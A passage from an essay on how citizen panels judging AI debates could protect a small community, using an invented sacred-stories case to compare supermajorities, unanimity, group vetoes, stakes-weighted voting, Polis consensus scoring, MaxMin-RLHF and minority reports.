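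Anthony McGann goes further in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004), arguing that majority rule protects minorities better than any higher threshold. Part of his argument rests on the number of votes needed to block a change. With a threshold t, a group that likes the default needs slightly more than 1 − t of the votes to keep it, and a group that dislikes the default needs t to change it. A group that might end up in either position should worry about the harder one, which requires the fewest votes when the threshold is barely above one half. At 80 percent, the sacred-stories community and its allies need 21 of 100 votes if they like the default and 80 if they don't. Under majority rule they need about 50 either way.

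McGann also argues that majority rule gives winners a reason not to treat losers too badly, because the losers can later bargain their way into a new majority. Suppose three equal groups share a budget of 90 million, and two of them vote to take 45 million each and leave the third with nothing. Under majority rule, the third can offer one of them 50 million to switch sides and keep 40 million. If every group had to consent to a change, the third group would be stuck with nothing.

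This describes a parliament, where the same parties meet for years and vote on many subjects, better than it describes a panel. An AI debate has two answers and no budget to divide, and the panel disbands afterward. The community would have no future votes to trade, and a group with one seat in a hundred can rarely win concessions anyway. So McGann's conclusion that majority rule is the better protection doesn't hold for a single debate in which the default already favours the community, but his arithmetic about the default still applies in full.

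Melissa Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* (2014) gives a history of supermajority rules, which began as a way to relax unanimity. In 1179 the Catholic Church adopted a two-thirds rule for electing popes, so that a few hold-outs could no longer dispute the result. The East Belgian decree similarly aims for consensus but allows a four-fifths majority instead. People now mostly defend supermajorities as a check on majorities, but Schwartzberg objects to that use because it favours one side of the question. At 80 percent, 21 votes for the default defeat 79 against it, so each counts nearly four times as much. Any 21 people who back the default get this advantage, whether or not they are vulnerable. For example, if the assistant already retells the stories, the 21 could be the panellists who most want free access to everything.

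Schwartzberg prefers majority decisions with built-in delays and more deliberation. For an AI debate, that might mean a second vote some months after the first. The delay would give the community time to make its case, but in the broad majority version the community would still have to change the minds of more than a third of the outsiders. In the human chat groups, only about one person in ten changed sides.

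### Unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, one panelist can block a decision, but this protects a tiny community only if at least one member is on the panel and favours B. A random draw of 100 people leaves the community out 37 percent of the time.

This hardly matters in the invented case, where 85 percent of outsiders favour A, because the chance that all 99 of them support it is about one in ten million. It would matter if every outsider favoured A, because about 40 panels in 100 would then support A unanimously. One reserved seat would cut that to 10 in 100, and two would cut it to 1 in 100. So if the default is right, unanimity with two reserved seats protects even a community with no allies.

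The drawback of requiring unanimity is that everyone else gets a veto too. Suppose that one outsider in a hundred would refuse any change to what an assistant does. A panel of 99 outsiders would include at least one such person 63 percent of the time, so most proposals would fail whatever their merits. A lone dissenter also has to hold out against the rest of the panel, which AI judges were much less likely to do when their panel had to reach consensus.

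A unanimity rule can also distort votes without any social pressure, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, jurors read the evidence privately, and each wants to convict only if sufficiently sure of guilt. A juror's vote changes the result only when all the others vote to convict. Suppose there are 12 jurors, each with an 80% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and the other 11 vote according to their own reading. A juror who leans towards innocence can reason that their vote matters only if the other 11 all saw signs of guilt, and that 11 such readings against one make the odds of guilt about a million to one. The juror should therefore vote to convict despite the doubt.

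If all 12 reason this way, their votes carry less information, so the equilibrium lies in between. Let g be the chance that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, and h the chance that a juror votes to convict an innocent one. Doubtful jurors are torn between the two votes when

(h/g)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp),

where n is the number of jurors. With 12 jurors, p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, a juror who leans towards innocence votes to convict 58 percent of the time. The jury then convicts 0.7 percent of innocent defendants and acquits about 65 percent of guilty ones. If seven votes out of 12 were enough to convict, each juror would do best to vote honestly, and the rates would be 0.4 and 1.9 percent. Unanimity is worse on both counts, although people usually defend it as a protection for the innocent.

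Peter Coughlan replied in 2000 that real trials can end without a verdict and start again, and that jurors talk and take preliminary votes. He showed that under those conditions, jurors with similar standards of proof have good reason to reveal what they think, and unanimity performs well. A citizen panel that takes a provisional vote and then deliberates is closer to the jury he modeled.

The model also covers only part of what panellists decide, because everyone in it agrees on what a correct verdict is. On the sacred stories, that might be true of a question such as whether the elders consented to the collector's book. A panellist who doubts that they did might reason that 99 others can't all be wrong, and vote with them. But a community member who was there when the collector came knows more than the other 99, and one who thinks the elders' refusal should be final has no reason to change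 that view because of how the others vote.

### Do high thresholds make up for small panels?

Defenders of small assemblies sometimes use the 80 percent rule to answer the complaint that 40 people can't represent a country. They argue that if more than 80 percent of a panel want something, even an error of 30 points would leave a majority of the public in favour. Spada and Peixoto find this argument intuitive at first sight but reject it. They also note that the guides recommending 80 percent never mention sampling error.

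An 80 percent vote on a random panel of 40 is strong evidence of majority support, at least among the kind of people who accept invitations. If the public were evenly split, such a panel would produce a simple majority for policy A about 44 percent of the time, but at least 32 votes for A only about once in 11,000 draws. Failing to reach 80 percent is much weaker evidence about public opinion. If 75 percent of the public supported a policy, a panel of 40 would miss the threshold seven times in ten.

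Spada and Peixoto argue that when nearly everyone must agree, members settle for shallow agreements, and an assembly gives up radical proposals that most of the public might want. They acknowledge that no case studies show this and doubt that any will, because of publication bias. Their example is a European panel that adopted a supermajority rule and produced recommendations that fitted the government's existing plans. But the panel also met for only two weekends and one online event, had no briefing packs, and recruited fewer than 2 percent of those invited, any of which could explain the result.

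The objection that supermajority thresholds lead to watered-down proposals loses some of its force when the panel judges a debate. An assembly that drafts its own proposals can water them down until 80 percent agree, but a debate panel can't edit either answer. At worst, the threshold leaves the default in place. If organisers chose the default because it is reversible, this bias toward the default is deliberate.

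Spada and Peixoto also suspect that supermajority rules discourage minorities and people with little political confidence from taking part. Most of their evidence is turnout in elections under different voting systems, and elections differ from panel discussions. The experiment in which outnumbered women spoke more under unanimity is closer to a lone community member's situation, but an 80 percent rule, unlike unanimity, lets the group go ahead without any one person.

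The objection most relevant to the sacred stories is that a threshold counts only the views panelists hold after they have talked. Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel choosing between two options. By chance, it includes nobody from a group whose arguments would have persuaded everyone to favour the second. Without those arguments, the panel overwhelmingly supports the first, which easily clears the threshold. For the sacred stories, the missing argument could be that the elders never agreed to the collector's book. If neither debater raised it and no community member was present, a panel could reach 90 percent for A while wrongly believing that the elders had agreed, and clearing a high threshold would make the result look more convincing than a narrow win.

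A defender of thresholds could accept all this and propose adding reserved seats. Two community members could correct the mistake, and with the threshold they would need to convince only a few people. Without those seats, the threshold does little for the community when most of the public is against it. In the broad majority version, a random panel of 40 would give A at least 80 percent about 83 times in 100, and two out of three such panels would include nobody from the community.

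## A separate vote for the community that bears the consequences

Under separate approval, Debater A can win the sacred stories debate only with more than half of all votes and more than half of the community's votes. Only 10 percent of community members favour A, so A fails in both the divided and the broad majority versions, and would fail even if every outsider voted for A. To block A in that case with extra seats instead, the community would need 56 of the 100.

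Separate approval is hard to justify because it lets 1 percent of the population stop something that everyone else wants. Its defenders usually argue that the 1 percent have more at stake.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. By this principle, the 37 panels in 100 that include nobody from the community are flawed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy finds the principle vague on two points. "Having a say" might mean a vote, or it might mean a chance to negotiate, as Canada can with the United States over acid rain that drifts across the border. "Affected" can cover almost anybody, since a person who buys a candy bar could have sent the money to someone poor in South Asia. The sacred stories debate also affects outsiders, who might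 want to hear the stories. So the principle gives everyone a say without settling how large each person's say should be.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, so strong feelings alone don't create one. On this view, giving everyone one vote suits a national election, where stakes are roughly equal, but poorly suits a decision in which a majority with little to lose can impose a large loss on a few people.

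A short theorem supports the proposal. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i fares under option x, and let f be a function that counts a loss more heavily when it falls on someone already badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

and everyone votes for the option that serves them better. Option x wins if its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents' weights. Those weights are the supporters' gains and the opponents' losses from choosing x, so x wins exactly when Σ f(Iᵢ(x)) is greater than Σ f(Iᵢ(y)). The weighted vote always picks the option that is better overall by this measure.

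Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who could measure the weights would still need the vote to find the answer, because a stake shows how much a person could gain or lose but not which option they would gain from. This fits the sacred stories fairly well. An outsider can see that members of the community have a lot at stake, but would not know without asking that one in ten would welcome the retelling.

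Each community member would need about 25 times an outsider's weight for B to win a weighted vote in the divided version, and 87 times in the broad majority version. If every outsider favoured A, each member would need 124 times. Requiring the community's separate approval blocks A in all three cases, so using it in the last case implies that a member's stake is at least 124 times an outsider's.

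Nobody can say whether 25 or 124 is nearer the truth, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a whole theory of justice. Angell and Huseby also defend weighted votes in *The All Affected Principle*, but argue that this way of setting the weights faces serious objections. A veto requires the much simpler judgement that one group has far more at stake than everyone else. An independent body could make that judgement before the debate, perhaps at the community's request. The body would sometimes be wrong, but an organiser could explain a yes-or-no decision to the public more easily than a weight of 87.

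The theorem also assumes that people vote for their own interests, while panellists in a debate about values are supposed to judge which answer is right. It is odd to give less weight to the vote of an outsider who has thought carefully about religious freedom and access to knowledge just because that person has little to lose. Separate approval keeps outsiders' votes at full weight and then asks the community whether it accepts the result.

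### Persistent minorities and group vetoes

Another argument concerns how often a group loses. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) defines a persistent minority as a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way in votes. Christiano thinks a society should treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, and a group that always loses can see that it has no real influence. The majority may try to treat the minority well and fail every time because the two never agree on what good treatment is. A panel could mean well in voting for A, believing that a wider audience honours the stories.

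This argument fits the community only loosely, because one debate is a single loss and 1 percent of the population may be too few to count as a group of significant size. It would fit better if an AI company settled hundreds of questions by panel and the community lost whenever it disagreed with most outsiders, as it generally would under simple majority rule. Christiano proposes partial autonomy for the group or strong rights of consultation, which are milder than a general veto. Autonomy over its own stories would give the community a veto on this question, but A could still win if the community were only consulted.

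In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues more broadly against treating majority rule as the democratic norm. He says majority rule conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power a group gets from its numbers. On this view, institutions that check majorities, such as federalism, are not automatically undemocratic.

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that oppressed groups should be able to veto policies that affect them directly, and gave the examples of reproductive rights for women and land use on Indian reservations. She also proposed that public money help these groups organise, and that decision-makers have to show they had considered the groups' proposals. She did not want to give every interest group a veto, because she was concerned with what Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker* describes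 as social processes that leave whole groups subordinate.

Few policies affect only one group. Young (2005), in *Self-Determination as Non-Domination*, describes peoples who live alongside each other, share problems and limit one another's choices, while some individuals identify with several groups. Suppose a neighbouring people tells its own version of the sacred stories and wants everyone to hear them. Organisers could give both groups a veto, but each added veto would make changes rarer. If five groups each independently approved half of all proposals, only about 3 in 100 would pass. Organisers would do better to reserve separate approval for cases where one group's stake is much larger than the others'.

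### Vetoes in constitutions

Many constitutions require a double majority, which means a proposal has to win two counts. Switzerland amends its constitution only with a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, its federal states. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters backed a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The rule protects small cantons only as a group, since no canton can block a change alone. A community spread across the country would be a small minority in every canton.

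Australia has a rule much closer to separate approval. A constitutional amendment normally needs a national majority and a majority in four of the six states. Under section 128, an amendment that reduces one state's share of seats in parliament, or changes its borders, also needs a majority of the voters in that state. This gives the affected state a veto over those changes only.

Countries that divide power between rival communities often give each one a veto. Some Belgian laws need a majority in both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking language groups in parliament, plus two thirds of all votes. The German-speaking community, whose permanent citizens' assemblies have become a model elsewhere, makes up less than 1 percent of the population and has no such veto because it has no language group of its own in the federal parliament. Power-sharing vetoes usually belong to groups large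 enough to paralyse the state, so a community as small as the one in the invented case would probably not get one.

The vetoes also invite abuse. In Northern Ireland, any 30 members of the 108-seat Assembly could demand that a measure win support among both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. In November 2015, the Assembly voted 53 to 51 for same-sex marriage. The Democratic Unionist Party, which had enough members to make the demand by itself, used it to block the measure. The question did not obviously affect unionists and nationalists differently, and the same-sex couples it affected most had no veto.

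A small group could likewise use a veto to extract concessions on unrelated matters. This is harder in a debate with two fixed answers, because the community's voters have nothing to bargain over. If organisers also choose those voters by lot and keep the ballot secret, nobody can sell the outcome. The company might still offer the community money before the vote to win its support. That could be bribery or a fair price for the use of the stories, depending on who would receive the money and whether every voter knows about it. The Northern Irish case also suggests having somebody outside the group that holds the veto decide whether it applies to a question before anyone votes on it.

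### Free, prior and informed consent

If the community is an Indigenous people, the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) already sets an international standard for cases like this one. It refers repeatedly to free, prior and informed consent, which roughly means that a people decides without coercion, before the project or law goes ahead, and with a proper understanding of what it would do. Article 31 recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Article 11 requires states to offer redress for religious and spiritual property taken without consent, which might well cover the book that the collector published against the elders' wishes.

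The standard is weaker than its name suggests. The Declaration is not a treaty, and its obligations fall mainly on states, so it does not directly bind an AI company. Only some articles, such as the one on moving people off their land, make consent an absolute condition. For new laws, Article 19 requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and many governments read this as a duty to seek agreement rather than to get it. In 2004, the Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view of Canada's own duty to consult, holding that consultation over unresolved land claims does not give Indigenous peoples a veto.

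Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization binds the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it. Article 6, which the American Indian Law Program and Getches-Wilkinson Center at the University of Colorado quote, requires governments to consult the peoples concerned "in particular through their representative institutions" whenever a law or administrative measure may affect them directly. The aim is agreement or consent, but a government can meet the duty without reaching either. Christiano notes that this resembles the remedy he proposes for persistent minorities.

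None of these texts sets a voting rule or requires every member to agree. They leave a people to decide through its own procedures. Twenty-five community members drawn by lot are not a representative institution, so their separate vote isn't the people's consent in this sense. A company that treated it as consent could use a lottery to bypass the elders. Organisers should at least ask the community's own institutions first whether they accept such a vote.

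The standard also covers only Indigenous peoples. A small religious sect with secret texts would have the same complaint about an AI assistant but would have no comparable declaration to cite.

### Who belongs, and who decides for them

A separate vote needs a list of voters, and communities and governments have drawn up these lists unfairly. Until 1985, Canadian law took Indian status away from women who married men without it, and from their children, while non-Indian women who married status men gained full rights. *North American Indigenous Women* records that the women's return to reserves was still causing discord in many communities in 1993. In the United States, many tribes require a minimum share of Native ancestry, known as blood quantum. *Blood Quantum and the Ever Tightening Chokehold on Tribal Citizenship*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that this requirement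 excludes some people who grew up on tribal land or live there now.

Organisers could begin with the community's own roll and let other people with real ties to the community apply to be added. When opinion is lopsided, a few mistakes about who belongs won't change the result. If some people on the list were outsiders who thought as outsiders do, they would have to make up four fifths of it before A won a majority in the divided version, and a little over half in the broad majority version. But if members were split 55 to 45, a handful of disputed names could decide the vote, and organisers should hesitate to treat the result as the community's view.

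Leaders may not speak for everyone either. A council of elders might refuse permission that most younger members would grant, or grant it in return for a payment that the council keeps. A secret vote among members drawn by lot shows what the membership thinks, but it can weaken the institutions that hold the community together. As a compromise, the council could agree to the procedure and the members could vote on the answer. The 10 percent who favour A would still lose, as any minority does in a majority vote.

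The most serious worry about a community veto is harm inside the group. Suppose the question is whether an assistant should tell teenagers in a closed religious community how to leave it, and most adult members say no. The teenagers have the most at stake, but a veto would give the decision to the people they want to get away from. The principle of stakes itself therefore counts against the veto. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle inside families and religious groups too, and they doubt that people always join freely or can easily leave. Christiano argues that a democratic majority loses its authority when it clearly violates basic liberal rights, and the same limit could apply to a majority within the community.

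Organisers could therefore exclude some questions from separate approval in advance, such as anything that would keep members from learning about their own rights or safety. But most of the people writing the list of exclusions would be outsiders, whom communities with a history of forced assimilation may reasonably distrust. The conflict is milder for the sacred stories, because a veto would stop a company's product from telling them but the company would not stop members from sharing them.

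### What happens when the two votes disagree

If each answer needs approval from both the whole panel and the community, neither wins. A loses the community vote, and B gets about 40 votes in 100 on the whole panel in the divided version and 16 in the broad majority version. The default would then apply, so an assistant that already retells the stories would keep doing so.

It makes more sense to require the community's approval only for the answer that would burden it. The assistant would retell the stories only if both the panel and the community chose A. Otherwise it would not retell them, even if it had done so before. The community could block the retelling but could not force it on a public that opposed it.

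### How many members does a separate vote need?

A separate vote is only as reliable as its sample. If organisers ignored the requirement whenever a random panel of 100 included nobody from the community, A would fail on only about 59 panels in 100, even though nine in ten community members oppose it.

The table shows how often a random sample of community members has a majority against A, depending on how many members in the whole community oppose A. The sample sizes are odd to avoid ties.

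| Members voting | 60% oppose A | 70% oppose A | 90% oppose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 97% |
| 9 | 73% | 90% | over 99% |
| 25 | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| 65 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

For the sacred stories, where 90 percent of members oppose A, three voters would usually be enough to block A. But organisers don't know the figure in advance. If 60 percent of the community opposes A, nine voters would let it through 27 percent of the time. If 60 percent wanted the stories retold, nine voters would also block the retelling 27 percent of the time, against the wishes of both the community and the public.

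With 25 voters, organisers could also require a clear majority for a veto, such as 17 votes, or just over two thirds. An evenly split community would then block A by chance only 5 percent of the time instead of 50, and a community that was 90 percent opposed would almost always block it. But a community that was 60 percent opposed would block it only 27 percent of the time. This rule suits people who think a veto should require strong opposition, and makes it harder for a narrow faction to block everyone else.

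Reserving 25 of the panel's 100 seats for the community would supply enough community voters but distort the whole panel's vote. In the divided version, A's average on the whole panel would drop from 59.5 to 47.5, so A would lose the public's vote as well as the community's. Organisers could avoid this by keeping the panel of 100 in proportion to the population and drawing a second panel of 25 community members to watch the same debate and vote separately. At the typical acceptance rate, recruiting the second panel would take at least 625 invitations.

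If the panels are separate, outsiders might vote without ever hearing from a community member. The two panels could hold a joint session before voting, much as the two bodies in Porirua met near the end of their assembly. For a community of a few hundred people, organisers could skip the lottery and invite every adult to vote, which would remove sampling error except for any caused by people staying away.

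### Scoring answers group by group

Some software builds a version of separate approval into a single score. Polis is an open-source website on which people write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's, or pass. It sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, then gives each statement a score called group-informed consensus. The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

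score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ, where P = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2) in each group.

One group's strong opposition lowers the product even if the statement is popular with the other groups. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this kind of score to help choose principles for an AI model from statements by about 1,000 Americans.

Suppose that the two groups are the outsiders and the community, and ignore the added 1 and 2 for now. In the divided version, A scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. In the broad majority version, A scores 0.085 and B scores 0.135, so B wins both. But if 95 percent of outsiders favoured A, A would win by 0.095 to 0.045. The algebra shows why. With two groups whose support for A is a and b, A wins when

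ab > (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to a + b > 1.

Each group counts equally, whatever its size, and the answer with the higher average support across the two groups wins. This gives the community a lot of weight but not a veto, because A still wins if more than 90 percent of outsiders support it.

The added 1 and 2 limit the effect of very small groups, which here works against the community. If the community has only one panellist, who votes against A, its agreement rate with A is 1/3 instead of zero. On a panel that splits 84 to 16, A scores 0.28 and B 0.11, so A wins the version with a broad majority after all.

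Polis also forms its groups from voting patterns, without data on who belongs to the community. Members of a 1 percent community would probably end up in the same group as outsiders who vote much as they do. Suppose 60 percent of participants in the divided version form a group in which nine in ten choose A, and the other 40 percent form a group in which about 14 percent do. A then scores 0.124 and B 0.086. A wins because the community is part of a larger group that includes some of A's supporters. To protect the community, organisers would have to define the groups by membership instead, and they would then face the dispute over who belongs.

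### Training for the worst-off group

If a developer ran many panels and trained a model on their judgements, ordinary RLHF would build the majority's advantage into the model. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer, and then train the AI system to score well on it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many ratings each group supplies. For the sacred stories in the divided version, that average is the whole population's 59.5 percent for A. The paper also proves a lower bound on how badly the result must serve a group, and the bound is higher for groups with more distinctive views.

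Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a reward model for each group and trains the system to do as well as possible for whichever group is currently worst off:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over u of F_u(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ].

Here π stands for the system's way of answering, and F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's model gives it. The last term penalises moving too far from the original system, π_ref. The program doesn't need a list of who belongs to which group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their ratings, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During training it finds the group with the lowest reward, adjusts the system to raise that group's reward, and then checks which group is lowest again.

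In a small experiment, 80 percent of the simulated ratings favored positive film reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. In a larger experiment, the AI model GPT-4 imitated human raters. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model had an accuracy of 70.4 percent for the minority and 66.8 percent for the majority. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy fell to 42 percent for the minority and rose to 71.6 percent for the majority.

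On one set of preferences, the MaxMin system beat the original model 60 percent of the time when judged by the minority's preferences, compared with 45 percent for a system trained on the ten-to-one data. That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because MaxMin-RLHF used evenly sized groups, according to the described set-up. The gain was smaller against ordinary training on equal groups, which won 52 percent of the time.

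A short, positive review can satisfy both groups, but there is no similar compromise for the sacred stories. Suppose the system retells a story in a share x of its conversations, and each group's reward is the share of its members who approve of the system's behavior. In the divided version, the outsiders' reward is 0.4 + 0.2x and the community's is 0.9 − 0.8x. The lower of the two is highest at x = 0.5, where both equal 0.5, so the system would retell the story in half its conversations. For a community that wants to control who hears its stories, that is little better than always retelling them. If the developer requires one consistent answer, the worst-off group gets 0.1 if the system always retells the story (A) and 0.4 if it never does (B), so B wins.

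| Rule | Divided | Broad majority | If 95% of outsiders favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the panel | A | A | A |
| Separate approval needed for A | B | B | B |
| Group-informed consensus, groups set by membership | B | B | A |
| Best single answer for the worst-off group | B | B | A |

Later researchers have mostly kept the goal of helping the groups a system serves worst, while adjusting how strongly training favors them. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a method that trains without a separate reward model and repeatedly gives more weight to the groups the system currently serves badly. It reports that this narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34 percent on one benchmark, with no loss on average.

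*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares training for the average, the worst-off group and the best-off group with a scheme that gradually shifts weight towards poorly served groups. The gradual scheme did better for the worst-off group than plain averaging. *APPA* (2026) warns that training only for the worst-off group discards every other group's ratings at each step, so learning can stall once that group has caught up. Its scheme uses every group's ratings and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

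*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports the largest gains for minorities. Under ordinary training, the system matched the best-served group's preferences 56.2 percent of the time and those of two minority groups about 41 percent of the time. Learning each group's preferences separately raised the minorities to 68.8 and 73.1 percent and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The majority, apparently the group that began at 56.2 percent, gained only 7.3 points, which would leave it at 63.5 percent and the worst served of the three. Whether that is fairer depends, as with a veto, on whether one thinks the smaller groups had more at stake.

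None of this helps much if a group supplies too few ratings. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with progressively smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20 percent to treat the groups nearly equally. The likely error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of ratings, which is also why a vote among nine people is unreliable. If a community supplied 100 of 10,000 ratings, the error bound for its model would be about ten times as large as for a model trained on all of them.

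Their solution is to use everyone's ratings to learn the traits that people's preferences have in common, such as liking clear answers, and to use each group's own ratings only to learn how much each trait matters to that group. This won up to 20 percent more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue tasks. It could help the sacred-stories community, because between 15 and 40 percent of outsiders also favour B, and the model would learn from their ratings what respect for a community's permission looks like. If those outsiders favour B for another reason, such as a general dislike of AI systems that tell religious stories, the model would learn the wrong trait, and the community's few ratings might not be enough to correct it.

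## Minority reports and other records of dissent

Unlike extra seats, high thresholds and a separate vote, a minority report cannot change who wins the debate, so Debater A still wins. Because the majority gives nothing up, this is the easiest of the four devices to introduce, but by itself it does the least for the sacred-stories community. How much it helps depends on what the AI company has to do after reading the dissent.

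### How organisers record disagreement

The easiest record to produce is a published vote share for each recommendation. The Dutch national climate assembly gave 97 percent approval to preventing food waste and 80 percent to making clean driving available sooner, according to Environmental Psychology Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens' assembly*. The shares show that a fifth of the members didn't back the driving proposal, but not who they were or why.

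Vote shares matter most when a result is close. At the Irish assembly on drugs, 36 members, almost half of those present, voted to legalise and regulate cannabis, according to The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023). Anyone who read only the recommendations could miss how large this minority was. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2024) published its ballot results in the second volume of its report. One member said there had been some confusion about how the cannabis vote worked, so even an exact count may misstate what people wanted.

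A panel can also report its vote results beside a text that all its members wrote together. In 2024, the English jury on assisted dying presented its results beside a joint statement of principles (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Interim report*, 2024).

A minority report gives the dissenters' reasons in their own words. In its standard, Involve lists such a report as desirable "where relevant", but sets no length and does not require anyone to reply. Involve also asks organisers to let members express themselves individually, for instance on postcards or sticky notes, since a panellist who would never sign a dissent might still write a sentence this way.

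Minority reports can be short. In 2017, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia considered whether the city of Duncan should merge with neighbouring North Cowichan. In MASS LBP's *Final Report of the Duncan-North Cowichan Citizens' Assembly* (2017), the members' own report and recommendation take up about six pages, and the minority reports about two pages of the appendix.

The Victoria-Saanich Citizens' Assembly considered a similar merger nearby. Its 48 members met for eight full days and recommended that the two municipalities merge. A Saanich councillor, in the letter *Amalgamation could put Saanich's rural lands at risk*, puts the vote at 39 of 46, or 85 percent, which is very close to the panel's split in the broad majority version of the sacred stories. The final report included several minority reports. Saanich staff's summary for the council quoted the recommendation in full and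 listed nine further topics, but mentioned the minority reports in one sentence without describing them (District of Saanich, 2026).

The council put a non-binding question about the merger on the October 2026 ballot and offered voters the assembly's report as background, according to the District of Saanich's *Ballot question information*. Voters can therefore read the dissent, but it is in an appendix, so a community that relied on it to be heard would depend on voters reading that far. There is no sign that the dissent changed what the council did, and the councillor complains in the letter that the assembly should have set out benefits and risks neutrally.

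### The French convention on the end of life

France gave its dissenters far more room. In December 2022 its Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) convened 184 people drawn by lot to consider whether the rules on care for the dying suited every situation. They met for 27 days and heard from about 60 experts and public figures. Of the participants, 97 percent thought care had to improve. On assisted dying, meaning assisted suicide or euthanasia, 76 percent voted to allow it and 23 percent voted against.

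The members set out seven arguments for assisted dying and five against it in the same chapter, and gave the objections slightly more space. The opponents argued that a 2016 French law already allowed deep sedation until death for some patients, but that few people knew about it or applied it fully. They feared that disabled and dependent people might feel pressured to ask for death, and they feared for a health service in which many staff refuse to cause it. They also thought that assisted dying would damage solidarity, and that any conditions on it would loosen over time because each would come to look discriminatory.

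Members also sorted themselves into eight opinion groups, from those who wanted only the existing law to those who wanted access for anyone who asked. The opponents' group had its own three-page chapter, which lists what had moved some members towards refusal, such as testimony from care workers, examples from abroad that had failed to convince them, and the other side's arguments about minors, which had put them off. An annex adds individual testimonies. If a citizen panel gave a company a list like this, the company would learn which parts of the AI debate had influenced the dissenters as well as how many there were.

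Opponents could also influence the details without giving up their objection. When asked which form assisted dying should take, 18 percent answered that they opposed it altogether, and 14 percent did so when asked whether access should be conditional. Since 23 percent had voted no, some opponents apparently used the later votes to influence the terms. The convention then adopted its whole report with 92 percent of the vote, according to CESE. If the same people voted each time, at least 15 percent of voters must have opposed assisted dying and then approved a report that recommended it, most likely because the report described their view fairly.

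President Emmanuel Macron received the report on 3 April 2023. In *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2023) praised the members for giving the minority a place, and promised a bill by the end of that summer and a ten-year plan for palliative care. Better palliative care was the opponents' main demand, but nearly everyone else wanted it too, so the plan can't be credited to their dissent. The decision on minors is a better test of whether dissent had an effect. The members had remained deeply divided over whether to give minors access to assisted dying, and Macron took the lack of a conclusion as a reason not to do so. The open record of disagreement seems to have narrowed the government's plans, although the disagreement included people who supported assisted dying for adults. The Assemblée nationale records that members later presented the report to a committee examining the bill.

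### Oregon's statements for and against

Oregon voters decide directly on many proposed laws, known as measures. Since 2010 the state has used a Citizens' Initiative Review, in which about 20 randomly chosen voters study a measure for several days and write a page for the official voters' pamphlet.

Oregon law, as reproduced by Justia, guarantees space for dissent by requiring each panel to submit a statement in favour, a statement against and a list of key findings. If the panel is unanimous, it must print "No panelist took this position" in place of the missing statement. Each text can have up to 250 words, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, so a minority of three panellists gets as much space as a majority of 21. Ballotpedia also reports that campaigners who testified for either side can comment on the drafts.

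The panel votes below come from the statements that the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) has collected. The last column adds what voters then decided.

| Measure | Subject | Panel, for to against | Statewide vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 (2010) | Longer mandatory prison terms | 3–21 | Passed |
| 74 (2010) | Medical marijuana dispensaries | 13–11 | Failed |
| 82 (2012) | Private casinos | 7–17 | Failed |
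| 85 (2012) | Corporate tax refunds to schools | 19–5 | Passed |
| 90 (2014) | Open primary elections | 5–14 | Failed |
| 97 (2016) | Higher corporate taxes | 11–9 | Failed |

The key findings also protect a minority, because panellists vote on each fact separately from the measure. Five panellists opposed Measure 85, mainly because it could not guarantee schools any extra money. All 24 panellists accepted that point as a key finding. The five were outvoted on the measure, but voters read their main point as a finding of the whole panel.

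Measure 82 would have exposed the casinos of a small group, Oregon's Native American tribes, to new competition. Twenty of the 24 panellists agreed that private casinos could reduce the tribes' gaming revenue and harm the communities that depend on it. Only 17 opposed the measure, so at least three of its supporters agreed to a finding that weakened their own case. A panel on the sacred stories could likewise declare almost unanimously that the elders never agreed to the collector's book, yet still choose A.

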